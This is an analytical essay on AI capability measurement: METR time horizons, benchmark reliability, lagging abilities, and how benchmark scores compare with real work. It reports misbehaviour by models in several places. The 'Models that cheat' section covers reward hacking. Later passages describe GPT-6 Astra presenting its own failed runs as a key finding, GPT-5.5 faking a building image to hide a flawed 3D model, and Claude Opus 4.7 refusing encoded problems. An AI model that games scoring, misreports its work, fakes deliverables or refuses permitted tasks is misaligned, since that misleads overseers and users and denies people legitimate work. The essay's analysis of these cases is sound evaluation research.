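| Contest mathematics | MATH | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | A METR researcher timed himself on sample questions |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | Epoch AI's results for each question |
| Desktop programs | OSWorld | about 1 to 3 minutes | similar to software | Length of human demonstrations |
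| Websites | WebArena | about 1 to 3 minutes | similar to software | Times from published recordings |
| Self-driving | Tesla's driving software | separate method | about 20 months | Time between failures |

METR gives a single range for the software, mathematics and science tests as a group, so the table shouldn't be used to rank them. For the two computer-use tests, it gives a ratio (40 to 100 times shorter than the others), which the table converts to minutes using 100 minutes as the reference point.

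A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was nearly two years behind software. The ratio between two domains stays constant if they have the same doubling time, so computer use can catch up only if its horizon grows faster than software's. METR had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains usually grow faster.

Self-driving is the clearest exception. Its horizon slightly more than doubles in two years, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. Self-driving is also the only entry based on real-world use, and METR measured it differently. The slow growth could be typical of physical tasks, of real-world conditions, or only of one company's cars.

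#### How an assumed slope affects the result

METR knows which of its own tasks each model solved, but most public leaderboards give only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the reported score. When it tried this method on its own suite, the horizons were usually within 25% of the original estimates and always within a factor of two.

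The shortcut worked less well elsewhere. On LiveCodeBench the real slope is much steeper than 0.6, so it made the horizon appear to grow faster than it did. With a steeper slope, each doubling of length makes a task much harder, so a given rise in the score represents fewer doublings. If all the tasks had the same length and the true slope were 1.2, the true doubling time would be twice the estimate. OSWorld had only overall scores, and METR considers its result highly uncertain. The finding that computer use was improving as fast as software is therefore less certain than the finding that it was far behind.

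#### Where length doesn't predict difficulty

A horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for models. METR excluded benchmarks where this relation was weak (a slope below 0.25) for more than half of the models.

Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the curve were extended, accuracy would fall to 50% only beyond 1,000 minutes, but that doesn't mean the model can do 16 hours of human work. A person can skip through a long video to find the relevant part, and questions about a longer video don't necessarily take more steps to answer. METR also ran a small model on 3,000 questions labelled with the length of the relevant passages, and found no clear relation between that length and accuracy.

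More surprisingly, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones in SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, even though a job's price should reflect the hours an engineer needs. The METR note doesn't explain this result. The relation between task length and difficulty found in METR's tasks may therefore not hold for every kind of software work.

#### What has changed since 2025

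The best time horizon on METR's software tasks has risen from about 100 minutes to more than 16 hours, the longest that version 1.1 can measure reliably. Several of the other tests can no longer provide a comparison. The best models did almost as well on long GPQA Diamond questions as on short ones even in 2025, so METR couldn't measure their horizons reliably. METR suggested FrontierMath for future work because its ceiling was much higher, but the best models have since nearly reached that ceiling too.

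If the 2025 trend for computer use had continued, the horizon would have doubled every four months, from two minutes in March 2025 to about an hour by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 fully completes 55% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.1, so its horizon should be close to the time a typical task in that test takes a person. Researchers could therefore test the prediction by timing people on those tasks.

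Physical work probably remains much further behind. The METR note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when the best software horizons were several hours.

### How reliable the horizons are

#### Few people have done the longest tasks

In version 1.1, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Critics reasonably ask how anyone can know that a model has a 10-hour horizon when hardly anyone has timed people on tasks that long.

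Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than the horizons. If every human time were twice METR's estimate, every horizon would double too, and the number of doublings between two models wouldn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by including the uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

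An error that affects only long tasks doesn't cancel out when calculating the doubling time. Suppose the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If the tasks labelled 16 hours really take people 8, there were only three doublings, or one every 5.3 months. Such an error has little effect on the trend since 2019, because METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. But the claim that progress has sped up since 2024 depends on the last few doublings, where most of the task times are estimates. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this problem. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time. He has asked METR for the data to check.

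The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's workers start each task with little background knowledge, as a new employee or a freelancer would. Someone who already knows the project would finish sooner. METR therefore recommends reading a 2-hour task as two hours of work for a newcomer.

#### Models that cheat

A model sometimes gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a bug in it. This is called reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR finalizes the scores.

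How METR counts runs in which a model cheats can double the model's horizon, a difference equal to several months of apparent progress. Suppose that on 4-hour tasks a model succeeds honestly in 50% of runs, cheats in 15% and fails in 35%. If METR counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 50% and the horizon is 4 hours. If it leaves those runs out, the rate is 50/85, or 59%, and with a slope of 0.6 the horizon is about 6 hours. If it counts them as successes, the rate is 65% and the horizon is about 8 hours.

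Counting cheating as failure is the safest choice for measuring useful work, but it may underestimate a model that could have done the task without cheating. The same rule has to apply to every model. Otherwise, the change in rule could make a model that cheats more often than its predecessor seem to have improved a lot or hardly at all.

#### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score the result. METR acknowledges that much real work depends on earlier conversations, knowledge of the project and other people. Agents did worse on messier tasks in its original paper, and in later work, their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam argues that the charts badly mislead about real work, citing 80% horizons of roughly 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes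 on Google's.

According to the METR note, developers can train models on such tasks, so testers can avoid overstating real ability only if their tasks are more realistic than those AI companies have for training, which is hard to achieve. Like other test makers, METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, so its suite has the selection problem described earlier.

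These objections are strong reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to replace two days of an employee's work. They weaken the evidence for the trend less, because if horizons on real work are shorter than on tests by a constant factor, they still grow at the same rate, only later. If horizons double every four months, a tenfold gap is a delay of about 13 months.

It also isn't clear what a very long horizon would mean. Most projects that take a person months involve colleagues and feedback, but none of METR's earlier tasks included a multi-turn conversation with a person. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to complete a three-year project alone, or only with the guidance a manager normally gives. The suite had no tasks that could distinguish these two abilities.

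#### Tenfold increases that aren't equal

Hours look like a better unit than ECI points because everybody knows what an hour is. But the method also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve f, which all the models share:

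ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method requires f to be a straight line. The curve that fits the data best is close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller improvement in α than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

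To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted the curves to four-fifths of the data and predicted the rest. Their version predicted success better than METR's. The METR note had also described a more flexible curve as preferable, but METR wanted a method that was easy to understand and had too few tasks to fit many more parameters.

The best horizons crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023, at about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, at about an hour. Part of the rapid growth in those years may therefore come from the scale. The scale can't explain the growth since then, because f is close to straight beyond 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. The method doesn't build the trend in, because it calculates horizons without using release dates.

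Comparisons between domains are harder to justify. In 2025 the horizon for computer use was around two minutes, which is where the flat stretch begins for software. If computer use has a similar stretch, a modest improvement could raise its horizon from 2 to 30 minutes, and computer use would seem to be catching up quickly. If it doesn't, the same increase would require far more progress. Equal doubling times in two domains show equal improvement only if difficulty rises with human completion time in the same way in both. Checking that requires timing people on the tasks and having task-by-task results in each domain.

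## Finding the abilities that lag behind

The clearest gaps in 2026 are in judging open-ended work and recalling specialised facts. In 2025, models were also much worse at reading images than text. Models have since improved at some of the tasks where they lag, and there is no convincing evidence that any ability keeps getting worse from one generation to the next. Low scores alone are not enough to identify a gap, because the test may simply be hard.

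### Comparing a score with the model's general level

A better check is to predict a model's score from its results on other tests, then look for tests where it falls well short. The curve behind the ECI can supply the prediction. Suppose a company releases three models with general capabilities of 140, 150 and 160, and other companies' results give a test a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150. The last three columns are invented results:

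| General capability | Predicted score | Lower but rising | Flat | Getting worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 27% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 150 | 50% | 23% | 20% | 24% |
| 160 | 73% | 45% | 20% | 17% |

In the "lower but rising" column, each model scores what the curve predicts for a model 12 points less capable. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is a constant delay of about ten months. But the shortfall grows from 17 to 28 percentage points, so someone who looked only at the raw scores might think the ability was falling further behind.

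The second model scores between 20% and 24% in all three columns. We therefore can't tell from a single model's result whether an ability is rising, flat or declining.

A shortfall also has to be larger than chance would produce. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 of the Intelligence Index, so we would expect it to be near the top in physics. On the 40 hard questions from CritPt v2 it scored 61%, according to Artificial Analysis, behind GPT-6 Astra with 72% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 69%. This is weak evidence of a lag in physics, because with so few questions the 11-point gap to GPT-6 Astra is only about one standard error, if the two scores are independent. Searching a whole suite makes false alarms more likely. With ten models and nine tests, we would expect four or five of the 90 scores to differ from a correct prediction by more than two standard errors by chance alone.

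This method can find differences between developers, such as the contrast Epoch AI called "Claudiness", but it misses gaps that all models share. If every model lacks an ability, the calculation rates the test as harder, and no model scores lower than predicted. The ADeLe Team, a research group that favours another approach, criticises factor analysis for the same reason. An ability that most models lack doesn't explain the differences between them, so it never appears as a factor. To find a shared gap, researchers have to compare models with people or look at what each task requires.

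### When the design of a test lowers the score

*Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) tested whether models can combine skills from different domains. Each of its 30 private problems joins two to thirteen smaller ones from areas such as coding, mathematics, web search and data analysis. For example, an integral may contain constants that are the answers to other subproblems. Models could use all their tools but had only one attempt, and a script accepted only exact answers.

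GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 43.3%. The three models tested averaged 33.3%, compared with 42.9% on Humanity's Last Exam and 79.3% on ARC-AGI-2. One possible explanation is that models have the separate skills but can't combine them.

Chaining lowers scores even if combining the skills adds no difficulty. A model that solves each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes a chain of ten steps with probability

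0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If errors are independent, a model with a 95% success rate per step completes a ten-step problem about 60% of the time, and a model with a 99% rate completes it about 90% of the time. So scores on chained tests start low and can then rise quickly as models make fewer mistakes on each step. Swayne merged subproblems that models usually solve so that the whole problem would have a low pass rate, and he extended problems that the models had solved.

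To detect a real weakness in combining skills, a tester would run each subproblem separately, multiply the success rates and compare the product with the score on the full chain. In a seven-step chain, a success rate of about 89% per step would by itself produce GPT-5.5's score of 43.3%.

Many of the failures were also missing answers rather than wrong ones. Of the three models' 90 responses, 30 were correct, 20 were wrong, and 40 had no final answer that the script could find. Some models stopped early or reached a limit on tool calls. Swayne had also encoded some problems by adding 7,813 characters of irrelevant "user preferences" and replacing every word with a three-letter code. Four of the seven longest problems were encoded, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused all four, which Swayne attributes to overcautious safeguards.

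With only 30 problems, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's score runs from about 27% to 61%. Relay-Bench shows that models often fail to finish long, complicated requests, but it is weak evidence that they are bad at combining domains.

### Recalling facts and inventing them

HLE-Diamond gives a cleaner comparison because half of its 1,000 questions test reasoning and the other half knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that the leading models do worse on knowledge:

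| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% |

With 500 questions in each half, the 20-point gap for Opus 5.5 is about seven standard errors, so chance can't explain it. But the knowledge questions may simply be harder. The two percentages give us no reason to expect a model to find a question about an obscure fact as easy as one about a difficult argument.

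Comparing Astra with Opus 5.5 avoids this problem because both models answered the same questions. They are level on reasoning, but Astra is 8 points behind on knowledge, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. Relative to Opus 5.5, then, Astra's knowledge seems to lag behind its reasoning.

AA-Omniscience tests how much a model knows and whether it says it doesn't know or makes up an answer when it lacks a fact. Models with the same combined score can invent answers at different rates. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, Opus 5.5's score of 48 could mean 48% right answers and no wrong ones, or 74% right and 26% wrong. Artificial Analysis therefore counts the two parts separately in its Intelligence Index, giving 10% weight to accuracy and 5% to avoiding invented answers. The best combined score rose during 2026, so this ability as a whole belongs in the "lower but rising"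 column, though the rise could come from more knowledge, fewer invented answers or both.

Swayne also found that only one of the 20 wrong answers on Relay-Bench came from Claude Opus 4.7, which he takes as a sign that it is less inclined to invent answers. His own observations make this doubtful. He saw models fail a subproblem, guess and carry on, but never saw one stop because it couldn't solve one. Claude's missing answers included refusals and technical errors, so they don't show that it recognised what it didn't know.

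### Reading images

Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models from 2025 with people on three psychological tests, each in text and image versions. The first uses the Raven-style pattern puzzles described earlier. In the second, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening them without a reason. In the third, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, which changes without warning after five correct answers in a row.

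They scored the box search as

score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

A model that finds 20 of 24 tokens and makes 10 avoidable errors in 100 valid guesses scores 0.75. The models could see all their earlier moves, so the test measured how well they used that information rather than whether they could remember it.

On all three tests, models did better with text than with images. GPT-5 scored 0.631 on the box search from images alone and 0.989 when the images came with text that added no new information. Eleven people who could also see their earlier moves averaged 0.981. For people without that record, the hard part was remembering the moves. Several models scored very poorly on the harder image version even with the record.

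Format mattered even more for the pattern puzzles. People averaged 81.4% on the image version but only 43.0% on multiple-choice text puzzles, where GPT-5 scored 54.0%. These averages come from different puzzles and different people, and only nine people took the text version. Still, a text-only comparison would have put GPT-5 ahead of people at a kind of reasoning that many people can do better with pictures.

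Some models' scores also varied widely between runs. In three identical runs of the easier box search with images, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run could have made it look very poor or quite good at the task.

The study compared models from one period, so it can't show whether the gap between text and images was narrowing. It also limited reasoning to 4,000 tokens per turn in the box search and card sorting, which may have lowered some models' scores. Researchers would need to run the same tests on newer models to know whether the 2025 gap remains.

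### Rating tasks by the abilities they require

A model can fail an image puzzle because it misreads the picture or because it misses the pattern. Haznitrama and colleagues found both kinds of error. In the box search, stronger models more often lost track of which boxes they had opened, while weaker ones more often named boxes that didn't exist. Most benchmarks report only the failure, so it's hard to tell which ability lags behind.

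ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) is an attempt to separate the causes. It uses 18 abilities defined in advance, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of different sciences. Each ability has a rubric for rating the level a task requires. Researchers rate individual questions, give them to a model and plot its success rate against the required level of each ability. The resulting 18 curves form the model's profile.

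Suppose a model can usually handle reasoning demands up to level 5 but scientific knowledge demands only up to level 3. It will probably fail a question that requires level 4 in both, and its profile suggests that the reason is a lack of knowledge. Because the levels come from rubrics and not from other models' scores, a gap shows up even if all models share it.

#### Predicting success on new tasks

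Profiles are more useful if they also predict results on tasks that weren't used to build them. The ADeLe Team tested this for 15 models using AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

On unseen tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 for a small Llama model to 0.85 for GPT-4o and averaged about 0.80. The average was 0.82 on new questions from familiar tasks, so predictions were only slightly worse when the whole task was new. With an AUROC of 0.80, if we take one question the model answers correctly and one it answers incorrectly, the method ranks them in the wrong order about one time in five. That is accurate enough to identify the kinds of question a model will struggle with, but not to predict reliably whether it will answer a particular question correctly.

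The newest of the 15 models are OpenAI's o1 and small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1. For o1, the AUROC dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.81 on unseen ones, while for the weaker GPT-4o it was 0.85 on unseen tasks. This is a reason to repeat the test with current models, though one model isn't enough to show that profiles predict less well as models improve. The ADeLe Team also calls for a new version because models have changed so much since early 2025.

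#### Tests that measure something else

The team also rated the questions in 14 benchmarks and compared the abilities the questions required with those the designers claimed to test. For each benchmark, it calculated what share of the abilities on either list appeared on both. The share was highest for SciBench, at 40%, and zero for nine benchmarks, including one called "Reasoning". A low score on a reasoning test may therefore come from a lack of knowledge or from difficulty understanding the question.

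The list of 18 abilities is open to dispute, and the OECD and Google DeepMind have proposed different lists. The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice matters little as long as researchers check which abilities predict real results. That answers concerns about how the abilities are divided, but a profile cannot reveal a gap in an ability it omits. For instance, the first version of ADeLe covers language models and would have to be extended to images before it could detect the weakness that Haznitrama and colleagues found.

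### Judging work without an answer key

For some kinds of work, even writing a rubric is difficult. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how AI agents inside AI companies completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Progress on these projects was easy to check, as in rebuilding existing software or finding security flaws. The agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

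In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported METR's results on tasks that call for something closer to the judgment AI research requires. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments.

#### Designing evaluations

METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if METR set the bar below the quality its researchers would need.

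Evaluation design therefore seems to lag behind other abilities but to be improving. Two verbal grades aren't enough to tell how fast it is improving or when a model will produce a useful design. The grades also depend on the researchers' standards, which could shift from one year to the next. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like this to remain hard to establish.

#### Rating arguments

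Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA) for this task, since it had used LMCA to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) introduced LMCA, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains how the scoring works.

LMCA contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them. A human rater gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1: for overall quality, for its centrality (how much it bears on the position), strength, correctness and clarity, for how much dead weight it contains, and for whether it sticks to a single issue. The model reads the same position and critique and gives its own seven scores. For critiques that the human found reasonably clear, the error is

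0.5 × Δ(overall) + 0.2 × Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 × Δ(clarity) + 0.1 × Δ(correctness) + 0.05 × Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 × Δ(single issue)

where Δ is the absolute difference between the model's score and the human's. For unclear critiques, only the differences in overall quality and clarity count, each with a weight of one half.

Suppose a critique is well written but misses the point. The human scores it 0.2 overall, 0.1 for centrality and 0.5 for strength, while the model scores it 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. If their other scores match, the error is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.37. A lower average error across all the critiques means the model's scores are closer to the human's.

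Agreement with the reference rater is an imperfect measure of good judgment, because another careful person would also disagree with the rater on some critiques. A model's error therefore means little unless it is compared with other people's. Once models agree with the rater as closely as other people do, a further reduction in error might only mean that they have learned one person's taste. The November result avoids this problem because models were still worse than people. But without comparable results for earlier models, it can't show whether the ability is improving or flat.

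Outside METR, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports low but rising success on the company's own research tasks. On tasks that take people two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.

### Which gaps have closed

Mathematics was once the most obvious weakness of language models. In 2020, nearly all of GPT-3's worst subjects on MMLU involved it. It is no longer a typical weakness of the best models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

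Models also became much better at unfamiliar games within months, with the best ARC-AGI-3 scores rising from almost zero to 79% during 2026. Computer use has improved too, but even Claude Fable 5.2 fully completes only about half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.1.

These cases are a good reason not to assume that a current weakness will last, but they are a weaker guide to how quickly models will learn to judge research ideas. A program can check the answers in FrontierMath and the moves in ARC-AGI-3, while METR needed its own researchers to assess the evaluation designs. Gaps that closed are also easier to remember, because people keep writing about the breakthroughs.

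#### Gaps that opened later

Models can improve at everything and still develop new gaps if one ability advances faster than the others. GPT-3 did far better on US foreign policy than on subjects that involve calculation. The leading models of October 2026 do better on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond than on the knowledge half. Knowledge appears to have gone from the stronger ability to the weaker one, probably because reasoning improved faster and not because models know less. The tests' different questions could also explain part of this reversal, so showing when it happened would require testing older models on both halves of HLE-Diamond.

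The gap between coding and research judgment may have opened in a similar way. A model that can write only a few lines of working code is bad at both, so it has no noticeable gap. The gap becomes visible once agents can finish software projects that take experts weeks.

#### Flat and falling scores

Learning from experience is the best candidate for an ability that isn't improving, given Epoch AI's results with repeated play of a board game. But those results cover only one game, and a small improvement could have gone undetected.

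A lower benchmark score doesn't always mean that a model's abilities have declined. When a single release has a few lower scores, as Claude Fable 5.2 does, we can't tell a decline from noise or a change in priorities. New safeguards can also lower a score by making a model refuse unusual prompts, even if it could have solved the problems. This may have happened with Claude Opus 4.7 on Relay-Bench.

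Haznitrama and colleagues found that models did consistently better on multiple-choice pattern puzzles in text when their step-by-step reasoning was switched off (p = 0.021). They think that long reasoning led the models to consider too many of the wrong options. The effect was mixed when models had to write their own answer or work from images. The experiment compared two settings of the same models, so it doesn't show that newer models are worse than older ones. But it suggests that an ability could decline while most scores rise if developers made every new model reason for longer and users could no longer turn the reasoning off. Confirming such a decline would require falling scores across several successive models on the same test, under the same conditions and with refusals counted separately.

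## Comparing benchmark scores with real work

Models' competence on benchmarks carries over only partly to real work. In autumn 2026, the models with the highest benchmark scores did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, and agents at OpenAI and Google were reliable only on short research tasks. Success on real work is rising, but it isn't yet clear whether it is rising more slowly than benchmark scores.

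*Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, May 2025) asked why people still wrote their own emails if the best model could complete hour-long tasks half the time. Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, thought that the benchmarks overstated what models could do at work. Two readers then disagreed about how the gap would develop. Thomas Kwa, who worked on METR's time horizons, predicted that models would find tests closer to economic value harder by a constant factor but would improve on them at a similar rate. The other reader expected slower improvement. One round of testing is enough to find the gap in level that Kwa predicted, but finding the gap in trend that the other reader predicted takes at least two rounds with the same tasks and the same standard.

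### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho proposed picking tasks that people do regularly, judging how well AI does them, and checking again as models improve. He started with tasks from his own job. The AI failed all of them, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded the exercise in October in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Epoch AI, each model had about the same context as a new hire, with its own workspace and Google account. It got one attempt per task and no human help. The graders used a rubric of what they would expect from an employee's work, and the score is the share of those items the model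 met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because the same work from a human would have been rejected or sent back for revision. They also warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier items and missed the harder ones. In research design, for example, models came up with promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In graphic design, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

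In November, Hong tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real Epoch tasks (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch builds from dozens of benchmarks, so a top score on the index did not mean that a model could do Epoch's work to that standard.

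That is strong evidence of a gap in level, at least for one research organisation, but it tells us little about the trend, because an all-or-nothing standard can hide a lot of progress. Suppose a rubric has ten items and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. It meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 85% per item, it would meet all ten about 20% of the time, and at 93%, nearly half the time. Models could therefore improve for a long time before any of them passed a task, and then pass many tasks within a short period.

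The choice of tasks adds to this. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If they had kept it as a twelfth task with full marks, the average would have risen only from 65% to about 68%, but the number of tasks ready for automation would have gone from none to one. Dropping mastered tasks, as benchmark publishers do, makes the model's progress at work look smaller here than it is.

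A new hire's score on the same single attempt would also help show how much of the missing 35% comes from the models and how much from the conditions. Employees normally ask questions, show drafts and correct them, so a new hire's first draft written without any of that might fail the rubric too. The Epoch designer who made a cleaner chart than Fable 5.1 had the advantage of already knowing the house style.

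### Freelance projects and code that somebody has to accept

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had already paid for, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's result with a professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's to be at least as good. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that the best agent in October 2025, Manus, reached 2.5%. Eight months later Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%.

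The evaluators assessed only 218 of Fable 5's projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all the others, its success rate would still have been 14.6%. Part of the rise may come from better harnesses, because the evaluators now run models in coding tools such as Claude Code and let them operate graphical programs.

The index thus shows that models are far below professional quality but improving fast. A broad lead on benchmarks can also mean little for such work. Gemini 3 led the field on nineteen benchmarks at its launch, but Gemini 3 Pro automated only 1.25% of the freelance projects, near the bottom of the leaderboard. That is three projects out of 240, compared with six for a model at 2.5%, so its exact rank is mostly luck, but luck doesn't explain how far it falls short of professional quality.

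#### AI judges are too generous

Human evaluation is expensive, so the index also tested AI judges. They ranked the models in the right order, but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its actual 3D model was flawed. To notice the flaws, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect its geometry, but operating professional software is what current agents are worst at.

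Automatic grading may therefore distort the level of scores much more than their trend. If a judge always gives models two and a half to three times the credit they deserve, their scores still rise at roughly the right rate. The trend becomes unreliable if newer models learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

#### Passing tests and satisfying a maintainer

In software, a maintainer often decides which changes a project accepts. SWE-bench relies on automated tests, but a maintainer also cares whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated parts alone. FrontierCode 2.0 uses this higher standard. The best model scored 46% on it in October, while Claude Fable 5 had reached 95% on SWE-bench Verified in June.

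The 49-point difference can't all come from the standard, since the two benchmarks contain different tasks and leaked answers have probably raised the SWE-bench score. A cleaner test would have maintainers review changes that already pass SWE-bench's tests. If they rejected half, a score of 95% would correspond to about 48% acceptable work. Repeating the review with each new generation of models would show whether the gap is closing.

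### What agents achieve inside AI companies

AI companies can observe thousands of real requests to their agents. In its September post, OpenAI described a study of its own researchers' requests. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several ranges of task length.

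Researchers still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents succeeded on a hypothetical 40% of tasks of this length, they would have completed fewer than 20% without intervention. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, so agents might have been able to complete more tasks alone.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares these results with benchmarks. In November OpenAI published an update with a revised method and a longer series, and Google released a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, covering only one period. Naam estimates from these that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He then uses the ECI to estimate the 80% horizons that METR's tests would give. These are about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

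Both of the longer figures are estimates based on the rule of five ECI points per doubling. If that rule fails for the newest models, the gap could be smaller or larger than Naam calculates.

#### How much of the gap is real

METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, and an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this figure but points out that his gaps are larger. Dividing them by ten leaves factors of 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google. If horizons double every 4.3 months and the gap is constant, performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by about seven to nine months, instead of 22 or 23 without the correction.

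Ten is the upper end of the estimate, and the correction applies only if the companies' task lengths measure how long an insider would take. OpenAI's classifier estimates the time "a human" would take, which could mean the researcher who made the request or a competent person new to the work. If it means the newcomer, the two scales already match and the whole gap remains.

Unlike METR's tidy tasks, requests from colleagues can also be vague or impossible. Even a small share of impossible requests greatly shortens an 80% horizon. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve with METR's usual slope of 0.6, that divides the horizon by 2.2. If 15% are impossible, the horizon is divided by five, and if 20% are, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

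Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. He says the uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But the estimate depends heavily on the share of bad requests, which is hard to measure well because a clear request can look ambiguous when an agent misunderstands it.

The definition of success has the opposite effect. An OpenAI agent, unlike METR's agents, may get help from the researcher and still count as successful, so its unaided horizon is probably shorter than 16 minutes. The classifier may also overestimate success, as the AI judges of freelance work did, although OpenAI counted only tasks whose actual outcomes it could determine.

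Researchers also choose what to delegate. They may do a task themselves because they expect an agent to fail, which raises the agent's success rate, or because the task is so easy that explaining it would take longer than doing it. METR fixes its tasks in advance, so this choice affects only the companies' data.

These corrections are too uncertain to establish the size of the gap, but some gap would probably remain. Even the full tenfold correction for expertise leaves a factor of three or four, and removing human help would widen the gap again. The comparison supports Naam's claim that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean a model can reliably complete an ordinary assignment of that length, but it doesn't show that benchmarks exaggerate ability by a factor of 33 or 41.

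#### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also claims that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. It also fell far behind the forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

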